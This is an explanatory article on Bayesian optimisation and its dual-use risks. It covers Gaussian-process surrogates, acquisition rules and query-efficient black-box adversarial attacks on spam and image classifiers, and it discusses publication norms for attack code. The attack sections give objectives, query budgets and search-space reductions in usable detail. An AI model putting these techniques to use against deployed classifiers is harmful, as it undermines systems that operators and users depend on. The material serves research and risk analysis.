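# Dual-use risks of Bayesian optimisation, including adversarial attacks on machine learning models

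## How Bayesian optimisation works and what an adversarial example is

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good inputs to a process that is slow or expensive to test. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test, aiming to reach a good result in tens or hundreds of tests. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the idea to work by Kushner, Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1960s and 1970s, and reports that it drew far more attention after a 1998 article by Jones and colleagues. Interest within machine learning surged after *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) showed that the method could match or beat human experts at tuning learning algorithms.

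People ordinarily use Bayesian optimisation to tune software and run laboratory experiments, but some researchers have used it to attack machine learning models. They search for adversarial examples, which are inputs, often almost identical to normal ones, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists Bayesian optimisation among the known ways of producing them.

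### The loop

Let x be an input and f(x) the objective, the number that the search is meant to raise. In a materials laboratory, x might consist of a temperature, a pressure and a gas flow, and f(x) might be the carrier mobility of the resulting film. Both examples come from lists in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026). Nobody has a formula for f, so the only way to find f(x) is to run the test at x.

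The search starts from a few tests, often at random points, and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate to all the results so far. The surrogate is a statistical model that gives, for every untested x, a prediction of f(x) and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
2. Find the x with the highest acquisition function. This is a score that combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number.
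3. Test that x.
4. Add the result to the data and refit the surrogate.

The loop ends when the allowed number of tests is reached or a result is good enough. Step 2 saves time by using many evaluations of the acquisition function to choose each test of f. A test may take hours, but the acquisition function is a formula that a computer evaluates in very little time. It also has derivatives, so a standard gradient method can maximise it.

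### The surrogate: Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property is that the values of f at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients fix that distribution. The mean function gives the expected value of f before any test, and people often set it to a constant. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), and so encodes the assumption that nearby inputs have similar results. A common choice is

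k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the results at two inputs still resemble each other. A short length scale allows f to wiggle. A long one makes it smooth.

Now suppose that n tests at x₁, …, xₙ have returned the results y = (y₁, …, yₙ), without noise, and that the prior mean is zero. Write K for the n × n matrix of kernel values between the tested points, and k(x) for the column of kernel values between a new point x and each tested point. Bayes' rule then gives a normal distribution for f(x), with mean and variance

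μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed results, with weights that depend on how close x is to each tested point. The variance is its prior value k(x, x) minus the reduction due to the tests. It is zero at a tested point and returns to the prior value far from all of them. The second formula does not contain the results y, so for a fixed kernel, uncertainty depends only on where the tests took place. When tests are noisy, the same formulas apply with the noise variance added to the diagonal of K.

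In practice the length scale is unknown too, and the software estimates it from the data, usually by maximum likelihood. Snoek and colleagues argued that the kernel above produces functions too smooth for real problems, and proposed a kernel from the Matérn family that produces rougher functions.

### The rule for choosing the next test

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues set out two bad ways of using the surrogate in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). One is to test wherever uncertainty is greatest, which maps the whole function well but wastes tests on regions that are plainly poor. The other is to test wherever the predicted mean is highest, which tends to get stuck near the first decent result. Their rule, the upper confidence bound, adds the two quantities:

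UCB(x) = μ(x) + κ σ(x)

Here κ is a positive number that sets the weight on uncertainty. The score is an optimistic estimate of f(x), and the search tests the point with the highest score. A good result gives the search a better input, while a poor one removes the uncertainty at that point and lowers its score.

Expected improvement, the most widely used rule, comes from a thought experiment. Suppose that one test remains, and that at the end the user must settle for the best tested input. Call the best result so far b. A test at x improves on it by f(x) − b if that is positive, and otherwise by nothing. The value of f(x) is still unknown, but the surrogate supplies a normal distribution for it, so the average improvement has an exact formula:

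EI(x) = (μ(x) − b) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − b) / σ(x)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. EI rises with both the predicted mean and the standard deviation, so it also balances promise against uncertainty, but the user does not have to set a weight κ. The rule is optimal if exactly one test remains. If more remain, it is an approximation that ignores the later tests but works well.

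### A worked example

Take a single input x, the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and a prior mean of zero. One noise-free test at x = 0 has returned 1. With only one tested point, K is the number 1 and the formulas shrink to

μ(x) = exp(−x²/2) and σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²)

Suppose that the choice for the next test lies between 0.5, 1 and 2, and that κ = 2.

| x | Mean | Standard deviation | UCB score | Expected improvement |
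|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.82 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 2.12 | 0.10 |

The point 0.5 has the best prediction, but it is so close to the first test that there is little left to find out. The point 2 is almost unexplored, but nothing suggests that it is good. The next test goes to x = 1, and both rules agree on that. They disagree about second place: the confidence bound prefers the distant point and expected improvement the near one. (A search over all x, instead of three candidates, would put the highest UCB score at about 1.27 on either side of zero.)

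Suppose the test at x = 1 returns 1.4. After refitting, the predicted mean at x = 2 rises from 0.14 to 0.79, because the result at x = 1 was good, and the standard deviation falls from 0.99 to 0.74. The UCB score at x = 2 is now 2.27, compared with 1.67 at x = 0.5, where two nearby tests have removed nearly all the uncertainty. The next test is therefore at x = 2.

### Where the method works, and where it struggles

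This computation is worthwhile only when tests are scarce. Frazier describes the typical case as a few hundred tests at most, each of which may take hours, cost money for computing time or laboratory supplies, or depend on a human subject with limited patience. If a test takes a microsecond, a cruder method that runs millions of them will usually do better. The time needed for exact inference also grows with the cube of the number of tests, which is not a problem at 200 tests but is a serious burden at 20,000.

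On problems that suit it, Bayesian optimisation saves tests. Snoek and colleagues found the minimum of a standard two-input test function in fewer than half as many evaluations as a rival tuning algorithm needed. *Ax* (2025), which describes an open-source platform for such experiments, reports much better efficiency than grid search or random search. Meta, which released the platform, uses it to improve AI models, tune production infrastructure and help with hardware design (Meta, 2025). Materials scientists have connected the loop to automated equipment, so that the algorithm proposes a recipe, the machines make and measure the sample, and the result goes back into the surrogate. Wakabayashi and Otsuka survey such work on semiconductors, catalysts, batteries and alloys. *BoTorch* (Balandat, Karrer and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind another open library, lists robot control and chemical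 design among the method's uses.

The classic weakness of Bayesian optimisation is high dimension, meaning a large number of inputs to set at once. Frazier's rule of thumb is at most about 20. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, point out that the typical distance between two random points in a unit cube grows with the square root of the dimension, while the kernel falls off exponentially with the squared distance. At a length scale of 0.5, two points a typical distance apart have a correlation of about 0.7 in one dimension but about 0.0003 in 24. A test at one point then gives almost no information about any other. Hvarfner and colleagues found that even with 5,000 points in 24 dimensions, the surrogate treated its data as practically independent.

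That paper also showed that much of the trouble came from default settings. Making the expected length scale grow with the square root of the dimension, while leaving the rest of the standard recipe alone, gave good results on problems with up to thousands of inputs. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual kernel with a linear one, about the simplest model there is, after mapping the inputs onto a sphere so that the search would not go straight to the edges of the space. This method matched the best existing ones on tasks with 60 to 6,000 inputs.

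So the method can succeed well above 20 dimensions, even though a thousand tests are far too few to model a 6,000-dimensional function accurately. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) attributes good performance at around 1,000 dimensions mainly to local search, in which the algorithm keeps trying variations on the best input so far, and very little to how well the surrogate fits. In high dimensions, the method can often improve on a starting point but has no realistic chance of finding the best input overall.

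### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture, as a list of numbers, and returns a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a neural network mislabel an image by changing it in a way that people could hardly see. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could fool a second network that had learned from different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

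*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example similarly. Let x be a natural input, such as a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, where δ is a very small perturbation, that still looks natural but makes the network give the wrong output.

"Small" needs a measure, and attack papers mostly use one of two norms:

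‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single number, and the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. They can rank the same two changes in opposite order. For example, a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 0.05 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.05 and an l2 norm of about 26, while changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both. An l-infinity limit therefore permits a faint change spread over the whole picture, and a tight l2 limit favours a stronger change in a few places. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest norm a change can have and still count as a valid attack. It only approximates what people notice, and some attacks drop it. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, which anyone can see but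 few would find suspicious.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the model must give the specific label the attacker chose.

The choice of method depends more on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each input number to raise the error fastest. Szegedy and colleagues worked this way. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, as a customer of an online service would. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only this access, and uses "grey-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

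There are two kinds of black-box access. With soft-label access, the target model returns a score for every class, so an attacker who sees the score for "panda" fall from 0.98 to 0.91 knows that the last change helped. With hard-label access, the model returns only the top-scoring class, so the attacker sees "panda" until the label changes and can't tell which failed attempts came close.

Each submission is a query. The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may make on one input before the attempt counts as a failure, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed within that budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) notes that papers on query-limited attacks had typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries, and sets its own limit at 1,000. A success rate can't be interpreted without the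 budget, the bound ε, the norm and the type of access, since any attack looks better with a looser bound or more queries.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

These pieces fit into one statement. For an input x with correct label y, the attacker wants to

maximise f(δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The first constraint keeps the change small and the second keeps the result a valid image. The objective f depends on the attacker's access to the model. With soft labels, a natural choice is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. This difference starts negative, and the attack succeeds when it turns positive. For a targeted attack, f can be the score of the target class minus the highest score among all the others, which also turns positive when the attack succeeds. With hard labels, Shukla and colleagues set f to −1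 while the label is still correct and to 0 once it is wrong.

With white-box access, gradient methods solve this problem quickly without a surrogate. Without gradients, the problem closely resembles the one Bayesian optimisation was designed for. The attacker has no formula for f and no derivatives, only the value at each point tested. Under an l-infinity bound, the permitted region is a simple box, with an upper and a lower limit for each number. Queries are limited, and NIST names reducing their number as the primary challenge for black-box attacks. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) lists adversarial attacks with model tuning and reaction design as tasks where the number of queries is the main measure of a method. In an attack, a query to the target model replaces the furnace or the training run in step 3 of the loop.

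The attacker has an easier goal than the chemist, who wants the best catalyst available, because the attacker can stop at the first perturbation δ that changes the label, however far it is from the optimum. In high dimensions, Bayesian optimisation can still find local improvements on a starting point, which may be all the attack requires.

Bayesian optimisation is poorly suited to these attacks in two ways. Under hard-label access, every result before the first success is −1, so the surrogate can record which regions have failed but not which direction is better. The search space is also too large. That colour image has 268,203 numbers, more than forty times as many as the largest problem in the high-dimensional studies, and Shukla and colleagues call a direct search over them practically infeasible. Published attacks on large images therefore search a much smaller space and convert each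 candidate into a full-size perturbation before querying the target.

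## Why a general-purpose optimiser can be called dual-use

A technology is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. In export control, the term usually means civilian and military uses. Biosecurity specialists use it more narrowly, for research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Bayesian optimisation meets the broad definition, since people use it both to tune models and to fool them. Spreadsheets and linear algebra meet it too, so it gives a regulator or a conference reviewer almost nothing to act on. The narrow definition does have practical consequences, and whether Bayesian optimisation meets it depends on how directly a better optimiser leads to harm and how much harm it adds to what people could already do.

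### Misuse and sabotage

Misuse is running the search for a harmful purpose, with the search itself working as designed. Sabotage is corrupting a search that someone else is running for a legitimate purpose, for example by feeding it false results.

The worked example from the previous section shows that changing a single result can be enough to sabotage a search. Tests at x = 0 and x = 1 have returned 1 and 1.4. Suppose that the next test must be at either −1 or 2, and that κ is again 2. The UCB scores are 1.79 at −1 and 2.27 at 2, so the search moves right. If an intruder changes the second result from 1.4 to 0, the scores become 2.31 at −1 and 1.11 at 2, and the search moves left. With a fixed kernel, the tampering does not change the surrogate's uncertainty at either point, and the standard deviation remains 0.74 at both.

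Sabotage can be countered in the same ways as other data corruption, by securing the instruments, repeating surprising measurements and checking for outliers. These measures do not prevent misuse, because a malicious user also wants accurate results. The operator of a target model might even defend it by returning slightly false scores to sabotage an attacker's search. The rest of this section is about misuse.

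### The argument

The case for calling Bayesian optimisation dual-use in the narrow sense has four premises:

1. The method accepts any objective that comes back as a number.
2. Some harmful aims have an objective that an attacker can measure, but only at a cost.
3. Bayesian optimisation reaches a given result in fewer tests than its rivals.
4. The cost of testing holds some attackers back.

If all four are true, better Bayesian optimisation lets more attackers succeed. How many more depends on how the saving in tests compares with what attackers can afford. Suppose that an attacker can spend C in total, that setting up the attack costs F, and that each test costs c. An attack that needs n tests is feasible if F + nc ≤ C. If the best rival method needs n₀ tests and Bayesian optimisation needs a smaller number n₁, and the set-up cost is the same for both, then the choice of method changes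 the outcome only when

F + n₁c ≤ C < F + n₀c

As an invented example, suppose a service blocks any account after 1,000 suspicious queries. A rival method that needs 3,000 queries fails, while a Bayesian search that needs 400 succeeds. If the limit were 5,000, both would succeed, and if it were 200, neither would. The marginal risk, meaning the harm that the method makes possible beyond what existing methods allow, therefore comes only from attackers whose limit lies between 400 and 3,000 queries. The variable c can stand for money, a day's wait or a greater chance of getting caught.

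The conclusion is also about gross harm, which leaves out the benefit to defenders. A company that looks for failures in its own model before release saves as many tests as an attacker does. The two sides don't benefit equally, though, because an attacker needs only one input that works, while a defender has to find and fix most of them.

### What evidence each premise needs

Shukla and colleagues used the general-purpose library BoTorch to build their hard-label attack on image classifiers. One harmful search that runs on an ordinary library is enough to show that the method accepts any objective.

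The same optimiser can serve beneficial and harmful uses because it handles only numbers. In *LLaMEA-BO* (Li, van Stein and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote complete Bayesian optimisation programs to a code template, which required each program to accept a function that takes an array of numbers and returns a single number. Such a program treats the carrier mobility of a film and the score gap of a classifier in the same way. This also rules out content filtering, a common safeguard. The developer of an image generator can filter requests and pictures for forbidden content, but the numbers that enter and leave an optimiser have no content to check.

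Random search and evolutionary algorithms also accept any objective, so generality alone doesn't set Bayesian optimisation apart as dual-use. A general optimiser also needs to be adapted before it can be used in an attack. Shukla and colleagues had to supply the objective and the reduced search space, which contain most of the knowledge specific to their attack.

The premise about measurable aims needs evidence case by case. A number must track the harmful aim, the attacker must be able to obtain it repeatedly, and each test must take enough time or money for savings to matter. If tests are very quick and cheap, the attacker gains nothing from a surrogate model. A classifier behind a paid interface fits these conditions well. Many other harms don't, because the attacker can't repeat the test. Someone can try 200 altered images on a classifier, but nobody can rehearse a one-off physical attack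 200 times and learn from each attempt. A simulation or proxy measurement can stand in for the real test, though less accurately. Legitimate researchers face this gap too. *BOSS* (Moss, Beck and colleagues, 2020), which adapts Bayesian optimisation to search directly over strings such as gene sequences, scored genes by a folding energy computed in software, and acknowledged that this task might not be biologically meaningful on its own.

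To show that Bayesian optimisation needs fewer tests, a comparison must give each method the same budget, access to the target and search space. Researchers can easily overlook the search space. In *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026) found that when both methods drew candidates from the same region, a simple search with no surrogate did as well as a Gaussian process after 30 tests, although the Gaussian process was ahead after 20. They warn that a gain credited to the surrogate may come from the region the candidates are drawn from.

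*High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation with Variational Autoencoders and Deep Metric Learning* (Grosnit, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) reported a record score on a molecule-generation benchmark with 7,750 evaluations, where several earlier methods had used 250,500. Its method kept two standard components, a Gaussian process and expected improvement, but changed how a neural network arranged the search space. Attacks on large images also search a reduced space, so a fair comparison with random search and evolutionary methods must let them use that space too.

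Benchmarks can't establish that costs hold attackers back, because that is a claim about how people behave. Even if a benchmark shows that an attack takes 300 queries instead of 3,000, we would still need evidence that someone wanted to carry out the attack, could afford only 1,000 queries and had no easier route. That would require data on prices and query limits, on how quickly services notice and block attackers, and on what real attackers do when a method is too expensive. Some would open more accounts, while others would train a substitute model or abandon machine learning and bribe an employee.

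### What optimisation researchers say about misuse

General optimisation papers have mentioned misuse since at least 2020, usually in a few sentences near the end. Moss and colleagues wrote that wherever their method can find structures with beneficial properties, it could also find structures with malicious ones. They proposed that a human should always have the final say in how anyone uses an optimised structure, guided by the ethical frameworks of the field. This helps if a well-meaning laboratory finds something dangerous by accident, but not against deliberate misuse, because the person with the final say is then the one with the harmful aim.

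In *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023) call black-box optimisers "application-agnostic" and warn that the algorithms now used to design therapeutics and materials could in theory help people discover toxins or design weapons. They add that their own work is not especially open to misuse compared with what already exists.

Li and colleagues write that someone could tailor their generated programs to adversarial example search, or to model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs. They describe two precautions against misuse and side effects. The first is a sandbox, a closed environment that stops faulty generated code from running forever or leaking resources during evaluation. It protects the researchers' computers but doesn't restrict what later users do with the finished program. The second is a set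 of usage guidelines that discourage "privacy-violating optimisation", a phrase that plainly covers model inversion but less clearly covers an attack that makes a classifier misread a road sign. The group also released its work under a permissive licence, and lists as a benefit that non-specialists can adapt the code. This lowers the set-up cost F in the inequality above for everybody.

The two statements from 2026 are shorter. Průšek and colleagues end their list of limitations by noting that more efficient molecular optimisation carries potential dual-use risks if people apply it to harmful objectives. In *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, Oliveira (2026) describes the possible negative impacts as indirect and dependent on how others use black-box optimisers.

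According to all five statements, the method can serve harmful objectives as well as good ones. None includes evidence about attackers' budgets or estimates of how likely misuse is or how much a better method would contribute to it. How alarming a statement sounds is also a poor guide to the risk its paper poses. For example, the statement that mentions bioterror comes from a paper about making the surrogate's predictions more reliable.

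### The marginal-risk objection

Stanton and colleagues object that a new paper should be judged only by the harm it adds. An attacker who wants to optimise something can already use BoTorch, several other free libraries and decades of published methods. If one more paper would barely help that attacker, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the possible applications of the field as a whole are frightening.

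The objection is convincing for that paper. Stanton and colleagues adapted conformal prediction, a technique that adjusts a model's predicted ranges so that they contain the true result with a specified frequency. They say their main goal was not to beat existing optimisers. In their experiments, the new version needed fewer tests than the old one when the surrogate fitted the problem badly and about as many otherwise, so a typical attacker would save few tests by switching.

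The objection is harder to make when a paper promotes a large reduction in the number of evaluations. If chemists should adopt a method because it needs a thirtieth of the evaluations, an attacker with a similar problem has the same reason to adopt it. Answering this requires showing that the reduction does not carry over to harmful tasks. That is sometimes true, since a method that relies on 250,000 known molecules to organise its search space has no obvious use against a speech recogniser. But it needs an argument, and a general claim that the method works on many kinds of problem weakens that argument.

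Small improvements can also add up to a large one. If each of ten successive papers cuts the number of tests by 20%, each contribution may be modest, but together they reduce 1,000 tests to about 107. A rule that compares each paper only with the one before it does not measure this total reduction.

Still, the tenth paper contributes only one of the ten improvements, and withholding it would leave attackers needing 134 tests instead of 107. The benefits accumulate in the same way, and far more people tune models and run experiments than attack classifiers. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat individual papers on general methods as hazardous, but it does not show that progress in the whole field is harmless. Funders, conferences and the maintainers of large libraries are better placed to judge whether it is, because they can compare today's methods with those of five years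 ago instead of last month's.

### The NeurIPS guideline and three hard cases

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, gives authors a checklist to complete with their papers. In the version Oliveira completed in 2026, authors state whether they discuss the positive and negative effects of their work on society. Anyone who answers that there are none, or who does not discuss them, should explain why.

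The NeurIPS guidelines recognise that many papers are foundational. Authors should point out a "direct path to any negative applications", but they need not trace every remote one. For example, it is legitimate to point out that a better generative model could produce deepfakes for disinformation, but authors do not need to mention that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster.

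Tuning neural networks is a standard use of Bayesian optimisation, so the exemption fits it almost exactly. Oliveira could probably have relied on the exemption, because the paper proves how quickly a certain kind of search approaches the best input and illustrates the theory on a grid of 41 points. Oliveira still discussed impacts in a couple of sentences.

The exemption is sensible because if authors had to list remote misuses, every optimisation paper would carry the same paragraph and reviewers would stop reading it. But the guidelines give examples of a direct path without defining the term. One workable test is to ask what an attacker would still have to add.

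To misuse a tuning library, an attacker must supply nearly everything else: a target, access to it, an objective, and a search space small enough to handle. The library should be exempt from a dual-use warning, even though Shukla and colleagues used one to run their attack. If one attack were enough to show that a tool leads directly to misuse, every programming language would need a warning.

A general method is a harder case when its authors benchmark it on attacks. (*GRAPE* mentions adversarial attacks and is close to this case.) To run the benchmark, the authors must choose a target, write the attack objective and adjust the settings until the combination works. If they release all the code, an attacker has very little left to do. The exemption covers the algorithm but not the experiment, so the authors should discuss the attack even if it occupies half a page of a long paper. They could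 also release the optimiser and hold back the attack benchmark, which is not an option for someone whose whole contribution is the attack.

When the product is itself an attack, as with the hard-label method for images or a later one for graph classifiers, the path to misuse is direct, so the exemption does not apply. NeurIPS suggests mitigations that authors might discuss, including gated release, ways to monitor misuse, and "providing defenses in addition to attacks".

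The checklist may not require safeguards for an attack script. Its safeguards item covers data and models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets, and the suggested safeguards are usage restrictions and safety filters. An attack script is neither data nor a model, so an author who reads the item literally could mark it "not applicable". The impact item requires only a discussion, so an author can comply by candidly describing a dangerous application without doing anything about it.

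### Whether to publish attack code

The usual argument for publishing attacks is that the benefit of awareness outweighs the risk. People who deploy a classifier need to know how it fails, and if one research group found a vulnerability on an ordinary budget, others who would keep it secret could probably find it too. Publishing working code also matters, because a developer's claim that a model resists attack is weak until other people can test it with strong attacks. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences this way.

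Some attacks protect people. People can slightly alter their own photographs to make it harder for a face recognition system to match them to a name, which is technically an adversarial attack. They usually have no access to the system's weights, so the black-box methods in this literature apply. Whether the attack does harm depends on who operates the system. Hiding from a stalker who uses a face search engine is self-defence, but a wanted person can use the same technique to get past a border check. Restricting all attack code would take it away from people who use it to protect themselves as well as from those who use it to evade the law.

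The main argument against publishing code is that it reduces the skill an attack requires. Many more people can follow a repository's instructions than can implement a paper's equations. Vendors can often fix a reported flaw in ordinary software within weeks, but adversarial examples are not usually a single flaw. Attackers can use the code immediately, while the developer may have to retrain the model, the retrained model may have adversarial examples of its own, and copies of the old one may stay in cars and cameras for years.

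Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends mainly on what is being released. Keeping the optimiser secret achieves almost nothing, because public libraries already provide optimisers and a language model can write new ones. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash could write whole Bayesian optimisation programs, which typically run to fewer than 250 lines. On a standard suite of 24 test functions with five inputs each, the generated programs beat leading Bayesian optimisers on 19. But an attacker can't download the target-specific parts elsewhere: the objective, the reduced search space, the tuned settings and, above all, a list of inputs known to fool a particular product.

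Gated or delayed release makes sense for those parts. Under gated release, researchers can get the code if they identify themselves and explain what they want it for. NeurIPS leaves room for this, since it encourages code sharing but does not reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution. For closed models, it accepts access limited to registered users as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. However, the paper still describes the method, so a capable reader can rebuild what was withheld. Gating mostly stops people without the skill to do that, who are also the people that released code would help most.

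Delayed release suits an attack on a particular product. Researchers can tell the vendor privately, wait for a fix and then publish, as is common with software flaws. Delay works much less well for an attack on image classifiers in general. Researchers can't identify most of the thousands of operators they would need to notify, and waiting a few months gives those operators little chance to replace their models.

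## Attacking image classifiers with few queries

Researchers began using Bayesian optimisation to attack classifiers in 2017. By 2021 they had gone from attacking a spam filter with 57 inputs to attacking image classifiers with about 150,000, mainly by finding smaller spaces to search. The methods that lead recent benchmarks work differently, but later Bayesian attacks build on the ideas behind these early ones.

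### Spam and handwritten digits

A spammer probing a filter has reason to limit queries, because each one means sending an email and perhaps losing the account that sent it. Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017) used this as their test case in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*. Their data set described each of 4,601 emails by 57 numbers. They dropped two that took only whole values and searched over the other 55. The search tried to lower the probability that the filter would give the altered email its original label. The sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers (the l1 norm) could not exceed a limit C. They used the upper confidence bound to choose each query.

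Suya and colleagues attacked three filters with accuracies between 91% and 94%, and compared the results with a random search that drew altered emails from just inside the limit. Against a neural network with C = 10, the Bayesian attack needed 16 queries on average and the random search more than 400. They stopped the Bayesian attack at 50 queries and counted each failure as 500 queries, so an average of 16 means that at most about 3% of attacks failed. The Bayesian attack's advantage was greatest for small C, where random changes rarely work.

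Random search is a weak baseline, though, and the experiment was easier than real spamming because the search changed the 55 numbers directly. A spammer would also have to write an email that produces those numbers. Suya and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether the attack would scale to images or work when the filter returns only a label.

Co (2017) attacked classifiers of handwritten digits in the master's thesis *Bayesian Optimization for Black-Box Evasion of Machine Learning Systems*. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images, so each input had 784 numbers. The objective was the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct one. Each attack used 80 queries, 30 chosen at random and 50 by expected improvement.

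The hardest target was a convolutional network with 99% accuracy. Convolutional networks were the standard type of neural network for images at the time. The table shows how many of 100 digits each method made the network misread.

| Limit on l1 norm | Bayesian optimisation | Random search | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11 | 1 | 14 |
| 90 | 30 | 3 | 29 |
| 120 | 68 | 13 | 48 |
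| 150 | 99 | 32 | 62 |

The last column is a white-box attack, which uses the network's gradients, yet the black-box search beat it at high limits. That attack, the fast gradient sign method, was a weak baseline here because it takes only one step and is meant for an l-infinity bound, not the l1 limit that Co used. The high limits also allowed conspicuous changes. Co described the noise as barely visible up to a norm of 50 and fairly obstructive between 100 and 150, although a person could still read the digit.

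Co also tried to make the search easier with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. Searching over 15 to 75 of these directions instead of 784 pixels fooled the convolutional network on only 3 digits out of 100. Co attributed this to the reduction removing the features that the direct search had exploited. A smaller space helps an attacker only if it still contains adversarial examples, and this one apparently contained very few.

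### Why larger images defeated the plain method

Co noted that the attack needed scores and did not scale to high dimensions, and later work had to overcome both limitations. Even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers.

In *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020) explain that high dimension harms the choice of the next query as well as the surrogate. The work needed to maximise the acquisition function to a given accuracy grows exponentially with dimension, so even with a good surrogate, the search might fail to find the query that the acquisition function scores highest. They also mention an earlier attack that applied Bayesian optimisation to every pixel, which used few queries but produced badly distorted adversarial images.

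Plain Bayesian optimisation gained little over random search when Suwandi and Yin tested several optimisers on images in 2026. The optimisers searched the full pixel space for any change that produced a wrong label. On MNIST, Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement needed 1,589 queries on average and random search 1,971. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 2,563 and 3,222. The saving was about a fifth in both cases, whereas Suya and colleagues had cut the number of queries by a factor of about 25 on spam. Increasing the expected length scale with dimension, as Hvarfner and colleagues proposed, brought the averages down to 1,381 and 2,114, but an attacker with a budget of 1,000 queries would still usually fail.

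### Searching a small perturbation and enlarging it

Ru and colleagues designed a targeted soft-label attack. They changed three parts of the plain method: the objective, the search space and the surrogate.

Write pⱼ for the score that the target model gives class j, and t for the class the attacker wants. The objective is

y(δ) = log pₜ − log Σⱼ≠ₜ pⱼ

The logarithms matter most at the start, when pₜ is close to zero. If a perturbation raises pₜ from 0.0001 to 0.001, the plain difference between pₜ and the sum of the other scores rises by only 0.0018, which is easy to miss beside the large changes that come later. The logarithmic objective rises by 2.3, more than it does when pₜ goes from 0.3 to 0.5, so the surrogate can detect early progress. The objective turns positive once pₜ exceeds one half, but the attack can succeed sooner, because class t only needs to score higher than each of the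 other classes.

Ru and colleagues shrank the search space by searching for a low-resolution perturbation and enlarging it to the size of the image before each query. For CIFAR-10, the low-resolution perturbation was 14 by 14 pixels in three colours, which is 588 numbers instead of 3,072. They enlarged it by bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring values. An average can't be larger in magnitude than the largest value that goes into it, so a perturbation within the l-infinity bound stays within it after enlargement.

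ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, required a larger reduction in the number of values to search. The attack searched a grid of 48 by 48 pixels in three colours, then enlarged the result to 96 by 96 and finally to the full 299 by 299. This reduced the number of values from 268,203 to 6,912, which is still hundreds of times the traditional limit for Bayesian optimisation.

Enlargement produces smooth blotches, so the attack can't find adversarial examples that depend on fine detail, but it still works because many don't depend on it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019) justify the same idea by noting that neighbouring pixels in natural images are similar. Earlier research had found that the gradients of a classifier's error are also similar at neighbouring pixels, so if brightening one pixel helps the attack,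 brightening the pixels around it probably does too. Their soft-label attack copied each value of the small perturbation to a whole block of pixels. It was meant for budgets below 200 queries, and they reported that it used up to 80% fewer queries than the leading rivals at such budgets.

### A surrogate that adds up separate parts

With 588 numbers to search, an ordinary Gaussian process still has too little data. Ru and colleagues assumed that the objective is a sum of functions, each of which depends on its own group of inputs:

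y(δ) = y₁(δ₁) + y₂(δ₂) + … + y_M(δ_M)

Here δ₁ to δ_M are groups that share no inputs. If each part has its own Gaussian process, the sum is also a Gaussian process, and its kernel is the sum of the parts' kernels.

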